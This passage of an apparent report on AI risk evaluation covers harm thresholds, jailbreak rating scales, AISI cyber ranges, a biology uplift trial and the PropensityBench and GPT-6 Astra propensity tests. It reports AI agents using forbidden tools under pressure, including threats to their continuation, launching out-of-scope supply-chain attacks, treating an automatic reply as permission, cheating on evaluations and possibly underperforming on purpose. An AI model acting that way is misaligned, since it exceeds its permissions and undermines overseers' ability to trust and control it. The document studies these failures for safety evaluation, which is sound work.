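Take the version of the hospital attack in which the model works unattended, so that the legal definition can apply. Suppose evaluators run it 20 times on the imitation network and the model takes control in 6 of them. To estimate the casualties from a real attack, they multiply the length of the outage in days ($d$), the number of patients who need urgent care each day ($u$) and the fraction of those patients who die or suffer serious injury because of the disruption ($f$):

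$$N = d \times u \times f.$$

If a ten-day outage affects 400 urgent patients a day and harms 0.2 per cent of them, the attack harms 8 people. If it harms 2 per cent, the total is 80. The first estimate is well below California's threshold and the second is well above it. The test and the model's result, 6 successes in 20 runs, are the same in both cases.

These figures are invented, but the fraction is hard to estimate in real cases too. It depends on how far away the next emergency department is, whether it has spare beds and how well the staff can work on paper. A cybersecurity team has no special knowledge of any of this.

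The test provides some evidence about severity. A simulation can record how much of the network the model encrypted and whether it reached the backups, and both affect $d$. SaferAI allows for this by treating the harm from each successful attack as one of the quantities that AI might increase. But the simulation doesn't show how encrypting machines would lead to patients being injured.

A team that doesn't trust its value of $f$ can instead calculate the value above which the scenario crosses the severity threshold. With 4,000 urgent patients over the outage, this break-even value is 50/4,000, or 1.25 per cent. Publishing it is more useful than reporting only "severe", because emergency doctors can then debate whether a ten-day shutdown would seriously harm more than one urgent patient in eighty.

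### Bands instead of figures

Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks into bands instead of assigning single figures. According to Jackson and colleagues, assessors using this method estimate a band for each risk on standard scales of intensity and record the assumptions and uncertainty behind the estimate. This helps because people who would never agree on whether an attack costs $200 million or $600 million may readily agree that it costs between $100 million and $1 billion.

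Bands usually go into a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. If each band is ten times the size of the one below it, the band numbers behave like logarithms. Writing $p$ for the yearly probability of the attack and $h$ for the harm if it happens,

$$\log_{10}(p \times h) = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} h,$$

so moving up one severity band and down one likelihood band leaves the expected harm roughly where it was.

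Wide bands make estimates of expected harm imprecise. Suppose assessors put the hospital attack in the band from $100 million to $1 billion and give it a yearly probability between 1 and 10 per cent. The expected harm is then between $1 million and $100 million a year, a hundredfold range, although each judgement covered only a tenfold range. A matrix can also separate similar cases and group very different ones. Attacks costing $90 million and $110 million fall in separate bands, while attacks costing $110 million and $900 million fall in the same one.

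Bands don't remove the problem from the casualty example either, because a tenfold error in assumed harm moves the scenario by one whole band. If the rule is to restrict any model that reaches a particular cell of the matrix, that shift may determine whether a model is restricted. Bands do make the error easier to see, since a reader can ask what would happen if the scenario were one row higher.

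### Experts and past events

When nobody has counted the harm, evaluators can ask specialists to estimate it, preferably through a structured procedure that records how unsure they are. In cybersecurity, for example, analysts using Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) split risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be. They estimate a range of values for each and combine the ranges by computer simulation.

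Greater uncertainty about the cost of an attack can make a scenario look more severe, even if the typical (median) estimate stays the same. Suppose experts put the median cost of a hospital attack at $100 million and are 90 per cent sure that an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. If the estimate follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude), the chance of exceeding $1 billion is 5 per cent and the average cost is about $270 million. Now suppose a second panel agrees on the median but is less confident, with a range from about $3 million to $3 billion. The chance of exceeding $1 billion rises to 13 per cent, and the average cost more than triples, to about $850 million.

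An evaluator can reasonably accept this, because not knowing how bad something could be is a reason for caution. But the width of the range then needs as much scrutiny as its middle. Panels with little data tend to produce wide ranges, and the data they do have may conflict. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage and harm vary widely between sources, which makes it difficult even to check a model against past attacks.

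Extrapolating from past events has a similar weakness for the most severe outcomes. Cyble attributed 168 healthcare victims to the Qilin group. Suppose, for illustration, that none of those attacks killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate of attacks that do could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. With hundreds of attacks a year, that would mean several mass-casualty incidents annually. So 168 attacks without such an incident can't rule out a rate that most people would find intolerable.

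The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble recorded ones, which would be false if an AI model let criminals disable many hospitals at once. Past events are still the best check on the lower and middle parts of the range. If an expert's model implies that the average hospital attack injures 80 people, the records should already contain many disasters of that size, and an evaluator can check whether they do.

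### Adding up scores

When evaluators lack even rough quantities, they sometimes score each aspect of a danger on a short scale and combine the scores. The scales are ordinal, meaning a 3 is worse than a 2 but nobody has measured how much worse.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is a current example. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, so the framework grades one threat factor, the weak safeguard, in cyber scenarios. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments on the 2026 draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. Raters give each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four components:

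| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by a skilled person | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

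The first two components make up the severity category, and the last two make up the likelihood category. Raters add the two results to get a final rating from low to critical. "Severity" here describes how serious the technique is, not the harm in deaths or dollars, so a critical rating would make the casualty estimate for the hospital no less uncertain.

Adding the scores assumes that the step from 0 to 1 matters as much as the step from 2 to 3, and that a point on one component counts as much as a point on any other. An ordinal scale supports neither assumption, because its labels only record an order. If one jailbreak scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 1, the totals are 6 and 7, so the second looks worse. Changing the labels from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 3 and 9 keeps the same order, but the totals become 12 and 10, so the first looks worse even though the raters' judgements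 haven't changed.

Adding scores works properly only if each point multiplies the danger by the same factor. The scores are then logarithms, and adding them is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the risk matrix. Anthropic appears to have had this in mind in its draft scale, published in July 2026, which resembles the Forum's. Raters sum the scores from four similar components to get a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. It calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". For that to hold, a point for being easy to find would have to multiply the risk by the same amount as a point for giving attackers new abilities, and no one has shown that it does.

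Both drafts contain rules that override the sum. In the Forum's version, capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling on the rest of the rating. In Anthropic's, a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring, because a technique that adds nothing to what attackers already have poses little extra risk, however easily they can find it. Multiplying the scores would give that result automatically, but adding them does not, so the designers needed a separate rule.

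Severity is also hard to score because the factors interact. A jailbreak that unlocks one narrow task gets a low score for scope. That score is about right if the criminals can already do the task, but misleading if the task is the bottleneck in the hospital attack. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting raters use their judgement to raise a level when several open findings would be materially worse in combination, though they can't lower it below the calculated level.

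Both scales also measure capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical model jailbroken into identifying Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been serious then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. As in the hospital problem, the rating changes even though the model does the same thing.

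A moving baseline suits a team deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It works less well for tracking danger over years, because each model in a series could improve only slightly on the last and receive a low score, even though attackers end up far more capable than when the series began. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described the choice of baseline as an open question.

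A crude shared score is still useful because companies and governments that have to react to a jailbreak within hours need a common vocabulary and won't commission an expert study first. The ratings are most trustworthy at the extremes, where the four component scores are all high or all low. In the middle of the scale, the separate scores are more informative than their total.

### Do the lines have any justification?

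In a 2024 critique mainly of the first version of Anthropic's policy, Kasirzadeh argued that developers set quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification, which made it hard to define and measure catastrophic events reliably. She also objected that the policy's definition covered only devastation "directly caused" by a model and overlooked longer causal chains.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have since partly addressed the second complaint by requiring only that the model "materially contribute", which can cover a model that is one of several causes. The numbers are now public, binding in California, and soon binding in New York, but they still lack a justification. The spread of the 50-person threshold can make it look better supported than it is. New York aligned its law with California's, and Casper says that he and his co-authors adopted the same thresholds because frontier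 AI laws use them. That is a sensible way to keep research comparable with law, but repeating the threshold adds no evidence that 50 is the right number.

Karnofsky similarly observed that company policies presented their thresholds without explaining how they were chosen. He didn't see this as a reason to hold the policies back, because researching every part thoroughly first could take years while capabilities advanced. The case against waiting is even stronger for the hospital scenario, because complete data on how many people die when a whole region loses hospital care could only come from such an event.

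A stated number is also easier to criticize than a phrase like "serious harm". Anyone who thinks 50 deaths is too high can point to a scenario with 40 and ask why it doesn't count, whereas two people can both endorse "serious harm" while imagining harms a thousand times apart. That is a good reason to state a number, but there also needs to be a process for reviewing it. California's yearly review of definitions covers terms such as "frontier model" but not the harm threshold. New York's office for the RAISE Act must report annually from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the act, which gives legislators there a regular opportunity to reconsider the number.

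Another objection is that people neglect probability when an outcome is severe enough. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in September 2026, argues that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against human extinction. It cites the Manhattan Project as an example of better practice. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found that it could not.

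A scenario with ten million deaths and a yearly probability of one in a million has an expected toll of ten deaths a year, the same as a hospital attack that kills 80 people with a yearly probability of one in eight. Evaluators can use attack records and repeated trials to investigate the one-in-eight figure. They have no comparable way to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, and the ranking of the two scenarios depends entirely on that difference. The physicists could settle their question using the laws of nuclear reactions, but no equation gives the chance that a criminal group will choose a hospital.

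Severity lines can be used together with estimates of likelihood. SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", though it doesn't quantify either term, and Karnofsky ties each of his damage figures to a likelihood. A severity line is useful for deciding which scenarios deserve a careful estimate of probability, but it does harm when people treat crossing it as a reason to skip that estimate.

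People in older fields have faced both problems. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and concluded that the department shouldn't base decisions on it in its existing form. Among other faults, the assessment treated terrorists' choices as fixed probabilities, although terrorists adapt to defences, and it presented risks as relative shares, which hid their absolute size. Bank supervisors test how a bank would fare in a "severe but plausible" scenario, such as a deep recession, without needing an exact probability for it. They can base the severity on past recessions. An evaluator can use the same format for the hospital by stating the outage, the number of patients and the fraction harmed, and then reporting what the model did. But nothing comparable to the upper end of the range has happened, so the evaluator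 has to find other grounds for calling it plausible.

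## How is a combination turned into a test, and what have such tests found?

To turn a scenario with a stated severity into a test, evaluators have to decide where the test ends, which steps will really take place, what will stand in for the harmful parts, and what the model or the participants will be given. Each decision removes part of the scenario, which limits what the result can show.

### From the hospital scenario to a test

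No test can go as far as harming patients, so evaluators have to pick an earlier outcome that they can observe and that would probably lead to the harm. For the hospital, the outcome might be that the attacker controls the network's administrator accounts and can reach the backups. Access to one computer would be too early, because many attackers who get that far never disrupt anything.

Evaluators next choose which steps to test and which to assume the attacker has already completed. Before the criminals can take over the network, they have to choose a victim, obtain a model, get past its refusals and get onto at least one of the hospital's computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, leaves these steps out of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. AISI describes the ranges as chains of steps that begin once the attacker has access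 to the network. Leaving out the earlier steps matters little if real attackers can get in easily, but if getting in is the hardest part, a high score will exaggerate what the group could do.

Evaluators then replace whatever would be harmful or impractical to run:

| Part of the hospital scenario | What stands in for it | What the substitution removes |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's network | A smaller imitation network | Old equipment, forgotten accounts, and staff who make mistakes |
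| The security team | Nobody, or automated protection only | The chance that a person notices the attack and stops it |
| Patient records | Invented files | Real consequences, which might make a model more hesitant |
| The group's planning | A written goal | Time wasted on poor targets and bad ideas |
| The model's refusals | A version with its safeguards off | The skill and time needed to get past them |
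| The ransom and the disrupted care | Nothing, because the test ends earlier | Negotiation, payment, and all of the harm |

The imitation network has no security team, which makes an attack easier, but it also lacks forgotten accounts that an attacker could use. The success rate measured there could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in a real hospital.

A substitute is also safe only if the model stays inside it. AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and later disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the testing. Evaluators can reduce this danger by cutting the test off from the internet, but then the model can't look up documentation or download tools as a criminal group would.

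A test's difficulty depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to work, a limit usually stated in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising such limits changed which tasks agents could solve and even how fast the field appeared to be advancing, so scores from tests with different limits aren't directly comparable. Difficulty also depends on whether the model gets help. In the hospital scenario, a person steps in when the model gets stuck, but most automated tests have nobody to do this. AISI chose automation early on, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before its release, as its staff explained in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

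Success needs a definition that a program or a judge can apply consistently. Completing the whole attack is the clearest standard, but it doesn't distinguish a model that failed at the second step from one that nearly finished. Counting completed steps shows this difference, but it can mislead, because a model that completes two-thirds of the steps hasn't necessarily overcome two-thirds of the difficulty.

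Evaluators also need to check how the model reached its result. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer in a leftover file passes the test without having the skill. A failure can be just as misleading. The Frontier Model Forum lists two causes to rule out before treating a low score as a lack of ability: refusal and deliberate underperformance.

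The last part of the design is a control condition, which for uplift is a group without the model. To measure the maintenance agent's propensity, evaluators would run it once with a task it can finish by permitted means and once with a task it can't finish that way. Because controls with human participants are slow and expensive, many tests only compare one model with another and don't measure uplift.

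### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" because even its hardest single challenges tested skills in isolation. The range is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

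Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range. Other models followed within months:

| Model | Complete runs | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | |
| GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Also completed an industrial range in 3 of 10 runs |
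| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Its developer later released the model for anyone to run |

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports GPT-5.5's first result. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers the test that AISI and its American counterpart ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

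Ten runs are too few for a precise ranking. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. The step counts are more informative because a run that fails at step 25 still adds to the average.

Results from the range also show that a model can do well on single-skill tests but often fail to complete a chain of steps. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. However, it finished the 32-step attack in only 2 of its first 10 attempts.

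When a model fails partway through a chain, the later steps go untested. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. But AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computer part, so the test didn't measure its ability to attack industrial equipment. An evaluator could fix this by starting some runs after that point.

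The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carries no penalty, so a clumsy attack that a security team would notice within minutes scores as well as a quiet one. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access. That finding might apply to a neglected clinic, but not to a hospital system with staff who monitor its network.

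### A harder range with no planted route

By December 2026, AISI had results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company with stronger security controls that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a route to victory in The Last Ones, but its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted route, so the model has to discover a weakness that the designers didn't put there.

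Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. All three were tested on the same range, so the contrast is good evidence of a real difference between models. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but that is still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate of zero.

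Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, although neither includes the cost of getting past the safeguards, which AISI had turned off.

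The models were also supposed to start outside the network and break in, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems from the start, though without any login credentials. The result therefore covers an attack that starts from a partly compromised network. The planned next version will test inside and outside starts separately, and the difference between the two success rates would show how much having to break in reduces the models' chance of success.

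Several other factors favoured the models. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers but had no person or AI responding to incidents. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. But the network had none of the neglected older systems that make many real organisations easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

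Neither range measures uplift. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't test how much the models could help a human attacker. The estimate of 20 human hours for The Last Ones measures difficulty and was made without a control group. For the hospital scenario, the ranges support only the claim that a model could do a large part of the technical work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Unlike the ranges, a trial in biology had a control group. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, participants attempted five practical tasks that together model a demanding virology workflow. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people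 completed the core workflow.

Only four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) and five in the group without it (6.6 per cent) completed the task, so the models gave no detectable uplift in completion rate.

AISI had obtained a much more worrying result for a narrower task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol (a set of instructions for an experiment) for a difficult virology procedure with a model as with only the internet. The government's announcement of that report, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that models were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously beyond them.

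The two findings can both be true. A model may help a novice write a good protocol, but the novice may still fail to carry it out, which takes manual skill, the ability to notice when something has gone wrong and the patience to start again. So an evaluator who measures a fivefold improvement in one step can't assume that the whole chain becomes five times as likely to succeed, or even noticeably more likely.

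But the trial is weak evidence that there was *no* uplift. Only about 6 per cent of people succeeded unaided, so even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which the completion rate doesn't measure.

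The trial's age is a bigger problem for current decisions. It used models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. In cyber evaluations, models went from always failing Zero Energy to always solving it within a single generation. Nobody knows whether laboratory assistance has improved nearly as fast. Physical work has obstacles that a simulated network lacks, so progress may have been slower, but the old result is poor grounds for assuming that it was.

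As in other simulations, the organisers supplied the equipment and a clear goal, and participants had no reason to hide what they were doing. These advantages went to both groups, so they don't obviously bias the comparison, but they do limit it to whether a model helps someone who already has a place to work.

### Generating scenarios by the thousand

A range or a laboratory trial tests one path in depth. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead tests many paths in less depth. It runs 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure each, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The threat actor in all of them is the model itself, and each task tests whether it will take a forbidden shortcut when its permitted way of working fails.

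Each scenario starts from a domain of risk, a workplace, a role for the model and a dangerous capability. The domains are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers behaviour such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources. Language models turn these elements into a complete scenario with a task, rules, imitation tools and messages from colleagues. Software checks that the model can obtain all the information it needs to use the permitted tool. Fifty-four reviewers also assessed the scenarios, and the team removed those the reviewers flagged as incoherent.

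For example, the hospital maintenance agent must free up storage before a deadline, and it has two simulated tools that would each do this. One safely moves old files, and the other deletes the backups. The instructions forbid using the second tool and describe the damage it would cause.

Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error and an explanation that the fault lies elsewhere in the system, so the agent can't fix it by trying something different. The agent can keep trying, give up for the moment or use the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives the next of 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last and often coming from someone more senior. The six kinds of pressure include lack of time, financial loss, threats to the agent's continuation and the prospect of more power.

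Because both tools are easy to use, the design separates propensity from capability. The main measure, averaged equally over the four domains $d$, is

$$\text{PropensityScore} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d}\frac{\text{scenarios in } d \text{ where the model ever uses the forbidden tool}}{\text{all scenarios in } d}.$$

Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6 per cent without pressure messages and 46.9 per cent with them. The differences between models were large:

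| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The last column shows the scores after the team gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warning unchanged. The new name almost quadrupled o4-mini's score. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results either, because when the team asked the models whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time.

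Gemini 2.0 Flash's results are the best evidence for testing factors in combination. Without pressure, it looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4, but with pressure its score was more than six times as high. A developer who tested only without pressure would have had no reason to distinguish between the two models.

The comparison mixes pressure with repetition, though. The calm condition covers at most 12 turns, while the full run allows up to 156, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts against the model. Suppose a model had a 3.7 per cent chance of using it in each of the 13 rounds, regardless of the messages. Its score over the full run would be

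$$1-(1-0.037)^{13} \approx 0.39,$$

or 39 per cent, with no effect of pressure at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored twice that, so something beyond repetition was at work. The same calculation for o3 gives 25 per cent, well above its actual 10.5 per cent, which suggests that a model that has refused once tends to go on refusing. A control run with 12 neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of asking again.

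Sehwag and colleagues found some evidence that the messages themselves prompt the forbidden calls. For several models, a large share of these calls came immediately after a new message. In the runs where the models eventually used the tool, the average pressure level at which they did so was 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.8 for GPT-4o.

The scores measure how often models misbehave when the only way to finish the task is to break a rule. They don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work, where the permitted tool usually works. Each run also uses only one kind of pressure. A real maintenance agent might face a deadline and the threat of replacement at the same time, and the benchmark leaves 15 such pairs untested. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for understanding how the factors interact than for judging current products.

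### Would GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task?

In September 2026, AISI tested the propensity of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, using far fewer situations and a more detailed simulation. AISI gave the model a security task and watched whether it would launch a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

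GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, so this is a test of harm by the model itself, though the skill would be equally useful to a criminal.

One possible explanation is that the model misunderstood its instructions. AISI tested this by rewriting them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This makes confusion about the rules a much weaker explanation, though the rewording is only a partial control.

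The effect of permission is harder to interpret. Astra often asked whether it could go ahead, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, so part of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent may come from a reply that only Astra received. AISI could test this by replacing the reply with a denial of permission in half of the runs. A model that attacks after being denied permission is more dangerous than one that attacks because nobody is there to stop it, although an absent supervisor is realistic enough for the maintenance agent.

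The rates also combine propensity with capability, since completing an attack takes both. GPT-5.5's rate of zero could mean that it never tried to attack, or that it tried and failed. PropensityBench avoids this ambiguity by giving every model a working tool, but the situation it tests is much simpler. In AISI's test, the number of attempts would measure propensity better, and the share of attempts that succeeded would measure capability better.

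A test that finds no failures gives only weak reassurance. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. AISI says the main limitation of its own results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation, but still considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

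The scenario drew on earlier incidents in which agents had gone beyond their permitted targets. AISI found these incidents valuable for choosing what to test, but acknowledged that evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Selecting scenarios from past incidents, like selecting them from historical attacks, can therefore miss what has not happened before.

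### Which factors did the tests vary?

The designs differ less in subject than in which factors they leave free to change:

| Design | Varied | Held fixed | Granted for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's network ranges | The model and its token budget | The network and the goal | Access to the network, and freedom from human defenders |
| The laboratory trial | Whether a novice had AI | The tasks and the level of experience | A laboratory and a clear goal |
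| PropensityBench | The domain, workplace, role, pressure and tool name | A safe tool that always fails | A dangerous capability that always works |
| The Astra simulation | The model and the wording of its limits | The simulated surroundings | Disabled classifiers and a permissive automatic reply |

The ranges instruct the model to attack, so they don't measure its propensity to do so, while PropensityBench supplies the capability and measures only propensity. The maintenance agent would have to be both able and inclined to cause harm, so a model could score high on either test and still pose little danger in that role. Multiplying the two scores wouldn't solve this, because the model may behave differently when the harmful route takes 15 hours of difficult work than when it takes one tool call.

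None of the four designs varies the human attacker. The laboratory trial includes only novices, and the other three have no human attacker. The designs therefore don't show whether the model would help a hobbyist more than an experienced criminal group in the hospital scenario.

Cost is the main obstacle to testing every combination of conditions with human teams. Suppose evaluators wanted to vary the attackers' experience, their access to the model, and whether a live security team is present, with two options for each. That makes eight conditions. With ten teams in each and 20 hours per team, the study would take 1,600 team-hours, not counting the defenders' time. Automated runs are much cheaper, but they can't show what a person and a model achieve together.

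A smaller study could still fill the largest gap in the cyber results. Evaluators could test an older and a newer model on the same network, each with and without a live security team. This would require four conditions and no human attackers. If the newer model's advantage disappeared when defenders were present, the perfect scores on Zero Energy would be much less alarming for a hospital with a well-staffed security team. If the advantage remained, or grew because the model worked faster than the team could respond, the hospital would need a different defence.

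## What does combining factors do to the probability of harm?

AISI's ranges measure how often a model completes part of an attack. The danger to hospitals also depends on how many groups try, how often they try and how much damage each success does. SaferAI multiplies these quantities to get the expected harm per year:

$$R = N \times a \times p \times H$$

Here $N$ is the number of actors, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the probability that the whole chain of steps succeeds, and $H$ is the harm per success. Murray and colleagues separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI can change them for different reasons. It can lead more groups to try an attack by making it easier, and let each group try more often by making it faster.

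Take some invented figures for the hospital scenario, before and after a more capable model becomes available:

| Factor | Before | After | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 7.8% | 32.8% | 4.2 | 64% |
| Harm per success | $20 million | $25 million | 1.25 | 10% |
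| Expected harm per year | $311 million | $2.9 billion | 9.5 | |

Three of the four changes are modest, but all four together raise the expected harm more than ninefold. The last column uses the method in the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, in which a factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total. In the report's nine models, the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. Language models generated most of the estimates, and their stated reasons included the greater risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for extra attacks.

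Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors don't move together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure one likely link, which is that more groups will attempt an attack if attacks succeed more often. Suppose the rise in the chance of success from 7.8 to 32.8 per cent also doubled the number of groups attempting an attack. The risk would then be 8.4 times as high, rather than the 4.2 times expected from the higher chance of success alone.

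A small chance of success per attempt can also add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and criminals make 200 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success that year is 18 per cent.

### Five steps at 60 per cent

The probability $p$ itself combines the probabilities of several steps. Suppose the criminals have to get onto one of the hospital's computers, gain administrator rights, spread through the network, reach the backups and encrypt enough machines to disrupt care. If each step works 60 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the whole attack works with probability $0.6^5$, or 7.8 per cent. At 80 per cent per step, the figure is 32.8 per cent, so making every step a third more likely to work more than quadruples the attack's chance of success.

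Without independence, the step probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ only confine the answer to a range:

$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\big) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

If an attack needs five steps and each works at 60 per cent of hospitals, the whole attack could work at anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of them. Suppose 60 of every 100 hospitals are poorly defended against all five steps and the other 40 are well defended against all five. Each step works at the same 60 hospitals, so the whole attack does too. Now suppose every hospital is well defended against exactly two of the five steps, and each step is blocked at the same number of hospitals. Each step still works at 60 hospitals in 100, but the whole attack fails at all of them. An evaluator who knew only the five success rates couldn't tell which situation applied.

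The range is narrower when the steps are easy. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is between 50 and 90 per cent, and is 59 per cent if the steps are independent.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the exact chance that the whole attack succeeds, whether or not the steps are independent, if each chance is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. For the careless and careful hospitals, those chances are 60 per cent for getting onto a computer and 100 per cent for every later step. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. They argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough because failure at any step ends the attack.

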